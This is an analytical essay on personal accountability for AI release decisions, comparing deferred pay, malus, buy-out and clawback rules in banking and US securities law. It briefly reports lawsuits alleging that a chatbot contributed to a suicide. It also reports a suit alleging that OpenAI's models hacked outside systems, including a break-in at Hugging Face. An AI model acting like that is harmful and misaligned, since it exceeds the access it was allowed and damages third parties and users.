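The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who killed himself in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT, sued OpenAI and Altman that August. They allege that Altman overruled safety staff who wanted more time to test GPT-4o, so that OpenAI could launch it before a rival product from Google. OpenAI denies that it caused the death. Seven more lawsuits against the company and Altman followed in November 2025. In December, the estate of a Connecticut woman killed by her son sued OpenAI, Altman and Microsoft, making a similar allegation about testing.

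These cases concern a release decision and target the person said to have made it. They also show how hard it is to identify anyone less prominent. The Raine complaint lists unnamed "John Doe" employees as defendants because the family did not know who else was involved. A designated decider or safety officer who has since moved to firm B is far less likely to be named in a complaint than a famous chief executive.

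California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over the break-in at Hugging Face. The Los Angeles Times reported it as a suit against the company. The state alleges that inadequate safeguards made the attack foreseeable, so its lawyers will want to know which managers foresaw it. Basu cites a New York Times report that OpenAI executives had brushed aside internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. Such evidence could support later claims against individuals, including those who have left the company.

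Government agencies can sometimes go further than private plaintiffs. In 2023 the Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer protection agency, finalised an order against Drizly, an alcohol delivery company, and its chief executive, James Cory Rellas, after hackers took the data of about 2.5 million customers. Under the order, if Rellas becomes the chief executive, majority owner or a senior officer responsible for security at another business that holds data on more than 25,000 people, he must set up a security programme there.

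For data security, that order does almost exactly what the example calls for. It names a person, still applies after that person leaves, and affects firm B. The agency issued it under a general law against unfair and deceptive practices, which also applies to AI companies. But the agency has to investigate each case and either win it or negotiate a settlement, and it has rarely imposed such terms on an executive.

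### Company rules

Some AI developers assign accountability to a specific post. Anthropic has a Responsible Scaling Officer, and OpenAI gives the final decision to its chief executive or a designee. xAI, which now belongs to SpaceX, said in its 2025 risk management framework that it intended to assign a "risk owner" to each main danger, including cyberattacks and loss of control. These are all internal roles, and when someone leaves, the duties pass to the next holder.

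Links between pay and safety are harder to find. The clearest example at a company that builds AI is Microsoft's, which concerns cybersecurity. In 2024, after a government review blamed avoidable errors for letting Chinese hackers read American officials' email, Microsoft said that security work would determine a third of the individual performance part of each senior leader's bonus.

Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, also asked the board to reduce his cash bonus that year, and received $5.2 million instead of the formula's amount of about $10.7 million. His total pay still rose by 63%, to $79.1 million, because most of it was in shares. An annual bonus also does little to hold executives accountable for security failures discovered after Microsoft has paid it.

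### Proposals for personal liability

In 2024, Californian legislators came close to requiring large AI developers to designate senior staff responsible for compliance and send the state a yearly statement signed by the chief technology officer or someone more senior. The requirements were in Senator Scott Wiener's SB 1047, the predecessor of SB 53. Early versions of the bill made a knowingly false statement perjury. The start-up investors Y Combinator and Andreessen Horowitz opposed the bill, and critics warned that developers could go to jail for failing to predict how others would misuse their models.

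Wiener said this was false, because perjury requires a deliberate lie, not just a bad prediction. He still removed the criminal penalty but kept the signature requirement. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, mainly because it singled out the largest models whether or not they were used in risky settings. SB 53 passed a year later without the signature requirement.

Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who leads the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, goes much further in *Keep the Future Human* (2025). He would treat building or running a highly autonomous, general and capable system as an abnormally dangerous activity, like blasting with explosives. The companies involved would pay for any harm it caused, even if they had been careful. Executives and board members would be personally liable for gross negligence or wilful misconduct, with criminal penalties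 in the worst cases. Developers of weaker or more controllable systems would face only the ordinary rules, to encourage companies to build those instead.

A broader bill, the Corporate Executive Accountability Act, would also have covered the big AI firms. Senator Elizabeth Warren proposed it in 2019, after a series of scandals in which companies paid fines and their leaders kept their money. Executives of companies with more than $1 billion in annual revenue could have gone to prison for negligently allowing certain legal violations that affected at least 1% of the population of the country or a state. Congress did not pass it.

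Other countries go further than the United States in holding individuals responsible. British regulators can hold a named senior manager at a bank responsible for what happens in her area, including its use of AI, and Chinese authorities can fine individual managers at technology companies and ban them from senior posts. Some American proposals would instead license AI engineers.

A serious objection to personal liability is that an honest executive could face ruin over a harm her testers had no way to detect, which is why Aguirre limits it to gross negligence and worse. Fear of prosecution can also discourage people from reporting problems. American aviation regulators waive penalties for many unintentional violations that pilots and controllers report promptly, because they would rather learn about near misses than punish them. Safety staff at an AI firm might write fewer frank warnings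 if each one could become evidence against a colleague.

A gross negligence test also needs some agreement on what a careful release looks like. AI firms don't yet have one, and each sets its own thresholds. The state laws already penalise a company for breaking its published framework, and a legislature could start by extending that penalty to the executive who knowingly approved the breach. Executives would then have a personal reason to follow the framework, but also to keep it vague.

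## Deferred pay, and what happens to it when someone changes employer

The AI laws passed so far do not regulate the pay of the person who approves a release. In banking, British rules have since 2010 required banks to hold back part of the bonuses of staff whose decisions could seriously damage the bank. Since 2017 a further rule has covered staff who move to another bank before they receive that money. They are in almost the same position as the executive who leaves firm A.

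### Deferral, malus and ordinary vesting

Deferral means paying part of a bonus years after it was earned, so that the employer can still reduce or cancel it. Such a cut is called malus. Clawback, which means recovering money already paid, is harder.

AI companies also pay out share grants in instalments over several years, but the instalments depend on staying at the company, not on how carefully someone works. A banker's deferred bonus usually depends on staying too, but the bank can also cut it for the banker's conduct. The Prudential Regulation Authority's *Remuneration* (2025), its guidance to banks, classes awards that depend only on staying separately, as retention awards.

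Under the Prudential Regulation Authority's *PRA Rulebook* (2025), a bank should apply malus, which means cutting deferred pay, when it has reasonable evidence of misbehaviour or material error, or when the bank or the person's business unit suffers a material failure of risk management or a material fall in financial performance. A risk management failure counts even if it cost the bank no money. The PRA also expects banks to consider people who should have known about a problem and did nothing, senior staff who set the firm's strategy and culture, and those in charge of the controls that failed. While an investigation is open, the bank should stop the person's awards from vesting. Staff also have to promise not to hedge against cuts, for example by arranging for someone else to reimburse them.

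Banks have been reluctant to use malus on senior managers. The Prudential Regulation Authority reviewed cases in which a bank had cut some employees' pay after something went wrong, and found that no senior manager lost any pay in 80% of them. Since October 2025 banks have had to set criteria for holding people responsible because of their role or seniority, and to consider a cut whenever someone meets those criteria.

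### What Britain cut in 2025

The rules cover "material risk takers", the staff whose work can materially change a bank's risks. At first they had to wait at least three years for their deferred pay. A parliamentary commission on banking standards then argued for deferral of up to ten years. From 2016, senior managers had to wait seven years, with nothing vesting in the first three, and some other senior staff had to wait five.

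In October 2025 the Prudential Regulation Authority cut the minimum deferral period for bonuses to four years for everyone covered, with instalments from the first year. It had proposed five years for senior managers, but chose four after hearing from the industry. Banks must now defer 40% of a bonus up to £660,000 and 60% of anything above that. Previously, the 60% rate applied to the whole of any bonus of £500,000 or more. Staff are exempt from deferral if they earn no more than £660,000 in total and no more than a third of that is bonus.

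For a senior manager with a £1 million bonus, the change is large:

| | Before | Since October 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Amount deferred | £600,000 | £468,000 |
| Minimum wait for the last instalment | Seven years | Four years |
| First instalment | Year three | Year one |
| Still unpaid 30 months after the award, with yearly instalments | £600,000 | £234,000 |

A bank that discovered a problem after 30 months could previously cancel the whole deferred amount, but can now cancel less than half as much.

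The PRA's reasons were partly about competition for staff. Most other countries require shorter deferral, and banks had complained that the seven-year rule made it hard to recruit from abroad and from other sectors, including technology. The PRA also relied on its finding that 70% of problems surface within four years. For problems that surface later, it pointed to clawback, which still runs for at least seven years, and to banks' power to cut any bonus a person is still waiting for, whichever year's work it was for.

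The last safeguard helps only while the bank still owes the person something. Someone who has left usually has no newer bonuses to cut.

### The buy-out rule

A banker who resigns usually forfeits deferred bonuses, and the new bank often replaces them with a buy-out. Before 2017, bankers could escape malus this way.

The Prudential Regulation Authority's *Buy-outs of variable remuneration* (2016) describes four remedies that regulators considered. They could have banned buy-outs, but no other country was doing so and British banks would have found it harder to hire. Requiring the old bank to preserve the award after the banker left would have removed one of her reasons to stay, and cost banks money in cases where nobody would have offered a buy-out. Relying on clawback would have covered only the pay that had vested before she resigned. The PRA chose the fourth option, which was to let the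 old bank's judgement still apply to the award after the new bank had bought it out.

The procedure is set out in the Prudential Regulation Authority's *PRA Rulebook* (2016):

1. The banker asks her old bank for a remuneration statement. Within 14 working days it must tell her when she counted as a material risk taker, how much unvested pay she could have bought out, and how long malus and clawback would have applied to it.
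2. She gives the statement to the new bank. The buy-out cannot exceed the amount in her statements, and the deferral and clawback periods must be at least as long as those she had left. Her contract must allow the new bank to cut or recover the buy-out if the old bank tells it to.
3. The new bank sends the old one a buy-out notice, which confirms these terms and gives the amount and the periods.
4. Until the periods run out, the old bank must consider whether it would have cut or reclaimed her pay if she had stayed. If so, it works out how much. It has to give her its reasons, let her respond and take her response into account.
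5. Within 14 working days of its final determination, the old bank sends a reduction notice to her and to the new bank.
6. The new bank must cut the buy-out by that amount before the next instalment vests. If it has already paid the money, it must make all reasonable efforts to get it back.

The first draft of the rules required the new bank to trace a recruit's earlier employers. The Prudential Regulation Authority's *Buy-outs of variable remuneration* (2016) explains that banks objected to the work, so the final version gave the task to the banker. A useful side effect is that a banker with a doubtful record, who would rather her new employer had no contact with the old one, cannot get her buy-out without the paperwork that puts them in touch.

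The new bank carries out the old bank's decision and has no say in it, because the PRA thought it impractical for one bank to judge what happened inside another. This gives the old bank considerable power over someone who has left, possibly for a rival, and a large bank could threaten malus to discourage its staff from leaving. The PRA therefore gave bankers a right to sue the old bank for their losses if it decides unfairly. It also excluded a fall in the old bank's profits as a ground for cutting a buy-out. The remaining grounds are misbehaviour, material error and failures of risk management.

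### Gaps in the rule

The regime applies only if the old bank was subject to the pay rules and the new employer is a bank, building society or large investment firm that the PRA supervises. *UK PRA crack down on buy out awards* (HSF Kramer, October 2016) noted that the Financial Conduct Authority, which oversees most other British financial firms, had proposed nothing similar for the firms that it alone regulates. A banker who moves to one of those firms, to a bank in New York or to a technology company can have her bonus replaced with no conditions attached.

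For performance years starting on or after 8 December 2023, the PRA exempted banks with average assets of up to £4 billion, and some with up to £20 billion, from these rules. Small banks do not have to defer their own staff's pay, and the PRA accepted that copying a large bank's terms for one recruit was costly and complicated. It also wanted senior people to be willing to move to smaller firms. These aims are reasonable, but the exemption gave people a way to avoid malus by moving to a smaller bank.

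The rule also covers only pay that replaces what someone lost by moving. A new employer may instead offer a higher salary, which malus cannot reduce. The rulebook forbids disguising a buy-out as another kind of pay, but a supervisor would struggle to show that a generous salary was compensation for a lost bonus.

The number of reduction notices banks have sent matters more than any of these details. The 2016 proposal expected old employers to report each case to the PRA at least once a year, so the regulator should be able to count them. The number may be low, because the old bank bears the cost of the investigation and the risk that its former employee will sue, while the rule does not require the new bank to hand over the money it saves. A bank that spares its own senior managers in four cases out of five may also be reluctant to pursue one who has left.

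### Why longer deferral can backfire

Hoffmann, Inderst and Opp (2022) argue in *The Economics of Deferral and Clawback Requirements* that keeping pay at risk for longer does not necessarily make managers more careful, because shareholders design the pay to get the behaviour they want. If shareholders want more risk than is good for society, for example because they expect a government bailout to absorb the worst losses, a rule on the timing of bonuses does not change what they want. They can adjust whatever the rule does not cover, such as the salary or the size of the bonus.

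In their model, a manager decides once how much effort to put into controlling risk. Nobody sees her choice, but more effort lowers the bank's chance of failing in every later year, so each year of survival is further evidence that she was careful. The best contract pays her a bonus only if the bank is still standing on a set date. A later date gives better evidence, but she is impatient and wants more money for waiting. Her incentive to take care, in their formula, satisfies

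B × I(T) = c′(a)

where B is what the bonus is worth to her today, I(T) measures how much survival until date T reveals about her effort, and c′(a) is the cost to her of a little more effort at level a. Shareholders can therefore obtain more care with a bigger bonus or a later one.

When rival firms compete for a manager, what they would pay sets the total value of her package. Shareholders who want more care then have to pay her later. A minimum deferral period doesn't affect a contract that already pays late, but it raises the cost of one that pays a less careful manager early.

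Suppose rivals would offer a manager a package worth $1 million to her today, and that each year of waiting adds 10% to what shareholders must spend to give her the same value. For simplicity, assume her incentive equals the bonus's value in millions times the years she waits for it. Ordinary work requires an incentive of 2 and careful work an incentive of 4. Left to choose for themselves, shareholders would pay the whole $1 million after two years for ordinary work and after four for careful work.

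| Minimum deferral | Cost of ordinary work | Cost of careful work | Extra cost of care |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $1.21m | $1.46m | $0.25m |
| Four years | $1.23m | $1.46m | $0.23m |
| Ten years | $1.32m | $1.64m | $0.32m |

With a four-year minimum deferral, shareholders who want only ordinary work pay half the package as salary and defer the other half. This raises the cost of ordinary work slightly, so care becomes cheaper by comparison. With a ten-year minimum, the contracts for ordinary and careful work both shift heavily towards salary, but the careful manager still needs twice the bonus, and delaying a larger bonus costs more. Care then costs an extra $0.32 million, so shareholders will pay for less of it.

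If the manager has no good outside offers, shareholders can get more care by raising the bonus without changing the payment date. Even a short minimum deferral period may then make care relatively more expensive, depending on whether the information gained from waiting longer increases with the level of care. Very long deferral backfires in both cases.

Hoffmann and colleagues conclude that regulators should first make shareholders bear more of the losses, which for banks means requiring more capital, and should supplement this with moderate deferral for people with lucrative alternatives. Those people include many AI executives. But in this model the manager weighs outside offers before she signs, then makes one decision and never leaves. Kecht and Schneider studied bankers who could leave before their loans went bad, and found that better offers made them lend more riskily. The two results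 are compatible, because competition for talent can make deferral work as long as people still face the penalty after they move. The buy-out rule is meant to ensure that they do.

### What happened when banks deferred more

Shareholders seem to adjust contracts as the theory predicts, though not in every respect. In *Measuring the effects of bank remuneration rules* (2022), Sakalauskaite and Harris used the 2016 reform as a test because it lengthened deferral for some risk takers at each bank and left the rest at three years. They followed 778 people at five large British banks from 2014 to 2017, and the reform affected 298 of them.

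Total pay rose by 8.9% in 2016 for those facing longer deferral and by 6.8% for the others. Banks had also been deferring slightly more of each bonus than the rules required. They cut this voluntary extra from 4.7% of the bonus to 2.2% for the affected group, and from 4.5% to 3.5% for everyone else. Sakalauskaite and Harris estimate that waiting seven years instead of three costs a banker about 1.75% of a bonus when half of it is deferred. That is less than the estimated rise in pay, so banks may also have been compensating people for the risk of losing the money.

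The comparison has weaknesses. The affected staff were more senior, some may have been promoted that year, and those with seven-year deferral became personally answerable to regulators at the same time. But pay also rose for the five-year group, which didn't have that responsibility.

In 2024 the Prudential Regulation Authority cited this study as a sign that longer deferral had moved pay out of bonuses and into fixed salaries, and used the point to justify shortening deferral. Sakalauskaite and Harris did not find that effect, as the ratio of bonus to fixed pay fell by just over 5% in both groups.

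They did find such a shift under the bonus cap, an EU rule from 2014 that limited bonuses to 100% of fixed pay, or 200% if shareholders agreed. Among bankers close to the 200% limit, fixed pay grew about 5% faster the following year than it did for comparable colleagues, while total pay grew no differently. Only about 4% of the sample was that close to the limit. Fixed pay cannot be cut when a problem comes to light, and Britain abolished the cap in October 2023 largely for that reason. The PRA expects banks to shift pay back towards bonuses, which malus can reduce, but this study's data end in 2019, too early to show whether they have.

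Evidence about deferral's effect on risk is thinner than evidence about its effect on pay. Kleymenova and Tuna (2021), in *Regulation of Compensation and Systemic Risk*, examined Britain's first pay code of 2010. Systemic risk, the danger that one firm's trouble spreads through the financial system, increased after 2010 at both banks and other British companies, but it increased less at the banks, as regulators had hoped. However, the code introduced deferral together with payment in shares, and banks were facing many other new rules after the financial crisis, so the result does not isolate the effect of deferral. The study also found that more chief executives left without being forced out at banks than at other British firms. The code was intended to make executives think further ahead, but it may have encouraged some of them to leave.

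Cerasi and colleagues (2020), as summarised by Sakalauskaite and Harris, compared banks in countries that adopted the international pay standards of 2009 with banks elsewhere. Under the standards, top executives' pay became more closely tied to the risks they took. This should discourage short-sighted decisions, but the study did not compare the decisions themselves. In a model of bonuses that Jokivuolle, Keppo and Yuan calibrated to American banks, a cap on bonuses reduced risk-taking, while deferral alone made little difference.

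In a laboratory experiment, Harris and colleagues (2020; also summarised by Sakalauskaite and Harris) found that both malus and a bonus cap could curb excessive risk-taking. The cap worked less well when participants were paid for beating others than when they were paid for their own results. AI companies that reward staff for releasing a model before a rival are paying them for beating others.

### The executive at firm A under the British rule

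Suppose a law applied the buy-out rule to AI companies. When the executive leaves at month 12, firm A's statement shows $12 million of unvested shares with 36 months to run. Firm B may give her up to $12 million of its own shares, vesting no faster than the originals. It gives her the full amount, and half has vested by month 30. Investigators then find that the release caused serious harm, and firm A determines that she knowingly skipped tests. Firm A sends a reduction notice, and firm B cancels the unvested $6 million and tries to recover some of the shares that have vested.

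Malus can now apply to as much of her pay as if she had stayed. On the earlier assumptions, her expected loss from shipping early rises from $0.09 million to $0.42 million, which is still less than half of the $1 million she gains by doing so.

The payment schedule matters as much as the number of years. With monthly vesting, most of her shares have already vested by the time many harms appear, so malus can't cancel them. If the whole $16 million vested on one day at the end of year four, and firm B had to copy that schedule, her expected loss would be 0.10 × 0.70 × $16 million, or $1.12 million, slightly more than the reward. Until the 2025 reform, British senior managers had a schedule closer to this one, with nothing vesting for three years.

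Firm A's shareholders could easily cancel the effect, though. If they want the model released before a rival's, they can raise the reward for shipping early from $1 million to $1.5 million, and the executive is again better off skipping tests. Hoffmann and colleagues' argument about banks applies here with little change. Deferral works best against a manager who takes more risk than her employer wants, and much less well when the employer wants the risk too.

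### Adding malus to AI share awards

A normal four-year share grant already lasts about as long as the minimum deferral period for British bank bonuses. Up to 60% of such a bonus may be paid at once, whereas none of the shares vest at the start. But the grant has no condition about conduct. An AI company could add one to its next grant letters, allowing the board to cancel unvested shares if the holder knowingly approved a release that broke the company's own safety framework. This would require no new law or change to the four-year schedule.

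Cutting unvested shares would work less well for releases late in the grant. An executive who approves a model in month 40 of a four-year grant has only about $2.7 million of the original $16 million left to lose, and eight months later she has nothing left to lose unless the company has given her more shares. One solution would be to hold back a fixed amount of pay for four years after each release decision. Another is the British practice of allowing cuts to any unvested award, which would work as long as the company keeps making new awards.

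Moving to firm B also ties her wealth to a different company. While she holds firm A's shares, a disaster traced to its model reduces her wealth even if the board does nothing. After a buy-out she holds firm B's shares, which might rise in value if firm A has a scandal. The reduction notice is then the only part of the arrangement that still makes her lose money for the harm.

A company that adopted all this alone would be at a disadvantage in hiring, as British banks complained they were. Firm B could also ignore the notice, since nothing would oblige it to act. If the leading AI companies agreed to honour each other's notices, they might breach competition law, under which technology companies have already been penalised for agreeing not to recruit each other's staff. A statute would avoid these problems, but it would have to define carefully which employers it covered. Copying the British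 exemption for small firms would be a serious mistake, because an AI start-up with a few hundred staff can train a powerful model and is the kind of place a senior executive might go. Computing power would be a better test than assets or headcount.

Large joining offers could make even a statutory rule easy to avoid. The British cap on buy-outs depends on distinguishing pay that replaces lost pay from pay for future work. If firm B offers $30 million of new shares to an executive who is giving up $12 million, it can say that all of it is for future work and that there is no buy-out to reduce. A legislature could prevent this by treating any joining award as a buy-out up to the amount she forfeited, so that the reduction notice would apply to that part whatever firm B called it.

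Firm A's willingness to send the notice is harder to secure by law. Sending it would create evidence against the firm and reveal its failure to a direct rival, and the firm would get none of the money. An independent body could decide instead, but that would give outsiders access to the company's release records. British banks already have supervisors who can demand such records, while AI companies mostly do not.

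The people who test models need separate treatment. The PRA expects banks to keep the pay of risk and compliance staff independent of the business they check, so that a trading desk cannot influence the bonus of the person checking it. At an AI company, a safety tester who holds the same shares as other staff gains when a successful launch raises their value. Malus, which lets the company cut shares that haven't yet vested, would give her a reason to be careful, but it might also make her reluctant to approve anything. Paying testers more in salary and less in shares would reduce the conflict, but it would also leave less deferred pay to cut if they were careless.

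An executive who objected to the release and resigned could use the British procedure to answer firm A's case, and could sue if it cut her buy-out unfairly. She would still need proof that she objected, but the remuneration statement she takes with her lists only amounts and dates.

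## Clawback

Unlike malus, clawback applies to pay that has already vested or been paid out, so the company has to recover it from the recipient. She may have spent it, paid tax on it or joined a competitor. If she still works at the company, it can usually deduct the amount from her next award, but if she has left and refuses to pay, the company has to sue her.

Clawback can recover pay an executive has already received, which malus can't. Firm A's former executive has the $4 million of shares that vested before she left and the $1 million she earned for shipping the model early. A clawback term in her contract could cover both. No law requires AI companies to include such a term for safety failures, and the American rules that require clawback apply to misstated financial accounts.

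### American rules on false accounts

Congress passed section 304 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002, after the frauds at Enron and WorldCom. It applies when misconduct forces a listed company to restate (correct and reissue) its accounts. The chief executive and chief financial officer must then repay any bonus, incentive pay or share-based pay they received in the 12 months after the company first published the faulty accounts, according to the official text in govinfo's *Forfeiture of certain bonuses and profits*. They also owe any profit they made by selling the company's shares in those 12 months, according to the fuller text in FindLaw's *Forfeiture of certain bonuses and profits*.

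Section 304 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act allows the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) to recover pay from chief executives and chief financial officers even if they took no part in the misconduct and have since left the company. In 2009 the SEC sued Maynard Jenkins, who had retired two years earlier as chief executive of the car-parts retailer CSK Auto. The SEC did not accuse him of taking part in the company's accounting fraud, but in 2011 he agreed to return $2.8 million. William McGuire, who left the health insurer UnitedHealth Group in 2006 after a scandal over backdated share options, agreed in 2007 to give up about $448 million in bonuses, share profits and options. However, courts have held that only the SEC can enforce Section 304, and the legal scholar Jesse Fried counted just 14 enforcement actions between 2002 and 2012.

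Congress ordered a broader rule in the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, but the SEC did not finish it until 2022. Under Rule 10D-1, stock exchanges must delist any company that lacks a clawback policy meeting the SEC's terms. According to Gunderson Dettmer's *SEC Approves NYSE and Nasdaq Listing Standards*, the policy must cover current and former executive officers and the three completed financial years before a restatement, and it must apply whether or not anyone committed misconduct.

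The rule corrects overpayments and has little to do with punishment. It covers only pay that depended on financial results or the share price, and the company recovers only the excess. If an executive received a $2 million bonus for hitting a revenue target, and the corrected revenue would have earned her $1.4 million, she owes $600,000, even if she did nothing wrong and has already paid tax on it.

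Both rules remain in force in December 2026. *Is the SEC Clawback Rule Unlawful* (2025) questions the legality of Rule 10D-1, but the SEC could not simply drop the rule, because Congress required it. The SEC's *Executive Compensation Disclosure Reform* (2026), proposed on 13 November, would simplify what companies publish about executive pay, including clawbacks, but does not list Rule 10D-1 among the rules it would amend.

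The proposal would, however, make executive pay harder for outsiders to see. Companies now publish pay details for their chief executive, their finance chief and usually three others. Under the proposal, most would publish them only for the first two, according to Morrison Foerster's *SEC Proposes Executive and Director Compensation Disclosure Reforms* (2026). An AI company could then stop publishing the pay of a research or product chief who decides on releases. If the SEC adopts the change in 2027, companies would have to comply starting with their 2029 shareholder documents.

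### The British rule for banks

The Prudential Regulation Authority's clawback rule applies to bonuses awarded from 2015 onward and does not depend on the accounts. A bank must be able to recover a bonus on the same grounds that justify malus, except a fall in profits.

The clawback power lasts at least seven years from the date of the award. For senior managers, the bank must be able to extend it to ten years if an investigation is under way when the seven years end.

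| | Section 304 | Rule 10D-1 | British bank rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| What sets it off | Restatement caused by misconduct | Restatement, with or without misconduct | Misbehaviour, material error or failed risk management |
| Who must repay | Chief executive and chief financial officer | Current and former executive officers | Staff who can materially change the bank's risks, including leavers |
| What they repay | A year's incentive and share-based pay, plus profits on share sales | The excess over what correct figures would have earned | Some or all of the bonus |
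| Period covered | 12 months after the faulty accounts | Three financial years before the restatement | Seven years from the award, or ten during an investigation |
| Who enforces it | SEC | The company, which the exchange can delist | The bank, under its supervisor |

### When the accounts are correct

A dangerous release does not normally make a company's old accounts wrong. Suppose firm A pays victims $1 billion after investigators find the harm at month 30. It records the loss in that year's accounts. The accounts for the year of the release were correct given what firm A knew then, so it has nothing to restate, and neither American rule applies. The exception would be a company that knew it would probably have to pay and left the loss out of its accounts. Even then, the executives would repay money because the company hid the loss, not because they released the model.

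A further gap is that Rule 10D-1 does not cover shares that vest simply because someone stayed at the company, and those make up most of a typical AI executive's pay. Anthropic filed an *S-1* in October 2026 to sell its Class A shares to the public, and it must have a Rule 10D-1 policy if it lists on an American exchange. But the Amodeis' new share units do not depend on financial results, so the required policy would not cover them even if Anthropic had to restate its accounts.

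A board can adopt a broader clawback policy than the rule requires. After two crashes of the 737 MAX killed 346 people, Boeing widened its policy to cover executives who compromise product safety by breaking company rules or the law, or by negligently supervising someone who does. Its chief executive at the time of the crashes, Dennis Muilenburg, left in December 2019 with about $62 million in shares and pension benefits. An AI company could adopt similar wording now. It would do the most good if adopted before a disaster, though a board feels the least need for it then.

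### Wells Fargo

The American bank Wells Fargo used its own clawback terms in a case where its financial statements were essentially correct. Under pressure to meet sales targets, its branch staff opened accounts that customers had not asked for. In September 2016 the bank agreed to pay $185 million in penalties over about two million possibly unauthorised accounts, and it later raised its estimate to 3.5 million accounts. The first two million had brought in about $2.6 million in fees, far too little to require a restatement at a bank that earned more than $20 billion a year.

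The *Los Angeles Times* reported on the sales pressure at Wells Fargo's branches in December 2013. Carrie Tolstedt, who ran the branches, announced in July 2016 that she would retire at the end of the year, and the press estimated that she would take about $125 million with her. The board did not cut senior executives' pay until late September, a week after senators questioned the chief executive, John Stumpf, at a televised hearing. It then cancelled $41 million of his unvested shares and $19 million of hers. She left immediately, and he resigned in October.

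The board's independent directors commissioned an investigation. In April 2017, six months after Tolstedt and Stumpf had left, the directors acted again, cancelling about $47 million of Tolstedt's share options and reclaiming $28 million that the bank had paid Stumpf in March 2016.

So a board can penalise executives after they leave, and for misconduct that barely affects profits. But the bank had already paid out only $28 million of the roughly $135 million that the two executives lost. The rest was unvested shares and options that Tolstedt had not exercised, which the bank could cancel without collecting any money. Had she exercised the options and sold the shares before the scandal broke, the directors would have had to demand the money from a retired executive, with only the threat of a lawsuit to make her pay. A board would face the same difficulty with an AI executive who has already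 sold her shares to investors.

Neither executive had joined a competitor. The board acted only under intense public pressure, nearly three years after the first press report, which gives little reason to think it would have pursued a lesser-known manager over a less publicized failure.

### What clawback does to behaviour

Erkens, Gan and Yurtoglu (2018), in *Not all clawbacks are the same*, studied American companies outside finance that adopted clawbacks voluntarily between 2007 and 2013, before Rule 10D-1 existed. They analysed the wording of 4,464 provisions from 1,534 companies, counting each company once a year, and scored each provision from 0 to 5. A provision scored higher if it covered more staff, more kinds of pay and a longer period, obliged the company to act, and did not require proof of misconduct.

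The average score was only 1.85, and at least half the provisions scored zero for the period covered. Erkens and colleagues called a provision strong if it scored above the median for its year. They then paired 249 companies that adopted strong provisions with 249 similar companies that adopted weak ones, and compared the two groups before and after adoption.

| Share of company-years with | Strong: before | Strong: after | Weak: before | Weak: after |
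|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accounts later found to be wrong | 10.7% | 4.5% | 12.2% | 14.5% |
| The start of such an error | 4.9% | 1.6% | 5.6% | 6.0% |
| A change of chief executive | 12.0% | 8.1% | 10.5% | 10.1% |

Companies with strong clawback provisions more than halved their rate of false accounts, while those with weak ones did not reduce theirs significantly. Erkens and colleagues found no significant difference in any outcome between companies with weak provisions and similar companies with no clawback, and concluded that companies adopted weak clawbacks for show.

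Clawbacks may make executives less willing to admit errors. In a 2015 experiment by the accounting researcher Jonathan Pyzoha, finance executives resisted restatements when their own pay depended on the outcome. Erkens and colleagues therefore checked six other signs of reliable accounts, such as auditors' fees and reports of weak internal controls, and found that all six improved at companies with strong clawback provisions.

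It is harder to say how much of the improvement came from the clawback. Erkens and colleagues found that total pay for chief executives at strong adopters fell by about 17.5% compared with weak adopters. A strong clawback on its own should raise pay, because a chief executive who can lose money over a junior accountant's error should demand more for the added risk. Their explanation is that boards that adopted strong clawbacks were also improving their oversight and internal controls, which made errors less likely and so reduced the risk to executives. An AI company that copied the clause without improving its testing should expect a smaller benefit.

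Managers also adapt to whatever triggers a clawback. Chan et al. (2015) found that after companies adopted clawbacks, managers did less of the manipulation that leads to restatements, such as recording income too early. But they made more cuts to research spending and other real costs to make profits look better, so the total amount of manipulation did not fall. A safety clawback that applied only when someone broke the company's published framework could have the same effect, because an executive could pass every test in the framework while cutting tests it doesn't mention.

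*Clawback Provisions and Firm Risk* (Babenko et al., 2023) found that companies' share prices became less volatile after they adopted clawbacks. But volatility measures the risk to shareholders, and a model that helped people commit fraud could do a great deal of damage without moving its developer's share price.

In a Bank of England laboratory experiment, Harris and colleagues found that malus could curb excessive risk-taking. The researchers assigned the pay schemes, which avoids the problem that companies choose their own clawbacks. But they could also impose the loss automatically, so nobody had to decide whether a former colleague deserved to lose her bonus, or recover the money after she had left.

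### Objections to clawback

Employers can get around a clawback by paying more in forms it doesn't cover. Hoffmann and colleagues conclude that where competition for staff is strong, only a clawback covering salaries as well as bonuses would stop banks from doing this. The companies with strong provisions in Erkens and colleagues' study didn't do this, but they had adopted their clawbacks voluntarily and had no reason to evade them. Evasion would also be expensive for an AI company, because replacing $16 million of shares with salary would cost $16 million in cash, and the executive would lose the chance to gain from a rise in the share price. A rule could make evasion harder by covering all shares, including those that vest just for staying.

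Wage law is a more serious obstacle in California, where an employer may not take back wages it has already paid. Bonuses and shares count as wages once the employee has earned them. Companies can partly avoid this by stating that the employee does not earn an award until a later condition is met. In *Schachter v. Citigroup* (2009), the California Supreme Court allowed Citigroup to keep the unvested shares of a broker who resigned, because he had not earned them. A company could therefore state that shares vest provisionally at month 12 and are fully earned only when the clawback period ends. Courts have not ruled on such a clause for a safety failure seven years later, and a statute would be more reliable.

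Tax also complicates clawback. An executive in California may have paid about half the value of her shares in tax when they vested. If firm A demands the full value, she has to repay money that went to tax and then try to recover it.

Insurance could also cancel the penalty. Rule 10D-1 forbids a company from indemnifying current or former executive officers for the pay it recovers, according to the text PwC reproduces. The ban applies to the company recovering the money, so it would not stop a new employer from paying her back. A safety clawback would need a broader ban that covers any later employer.

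The last objection is that boards don't want to use the power. Like a reduction notice, a claim against a former executive would create evidence against firm A, and a lawsuit is also slow and expensive. Rule 10D-1 addresses this by making recovery compulsory, with narrow exceptions such as when collecting the money would cost more than the sum owed. This works for accounting errors because the amount can be calculated. But deciding whether a release was reckless takes judgment, and a board that wanted to avoid a claim could decide that it wasn't.

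One remedy is to let a regulator bring the claim, as the SEC can under section 304 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. Another is to require the board to publish its reasons whenever it decides not to recover any pay after a serious incident. The second is cheaper, but it would have little effect on a board willing to be criticised.

### OpenAI's exit agreements

Companies can also use clawback for purposes unrelated to safety. Until May 2024, OpenAI threatened to take back departing employees' vested equity unless they promised never to criticise the company. The promise was itself confidential, so signatories could not mention it. OpenAI could also exclude those who refused from share sales, which were the main way to turn equity into cash because the company was private.

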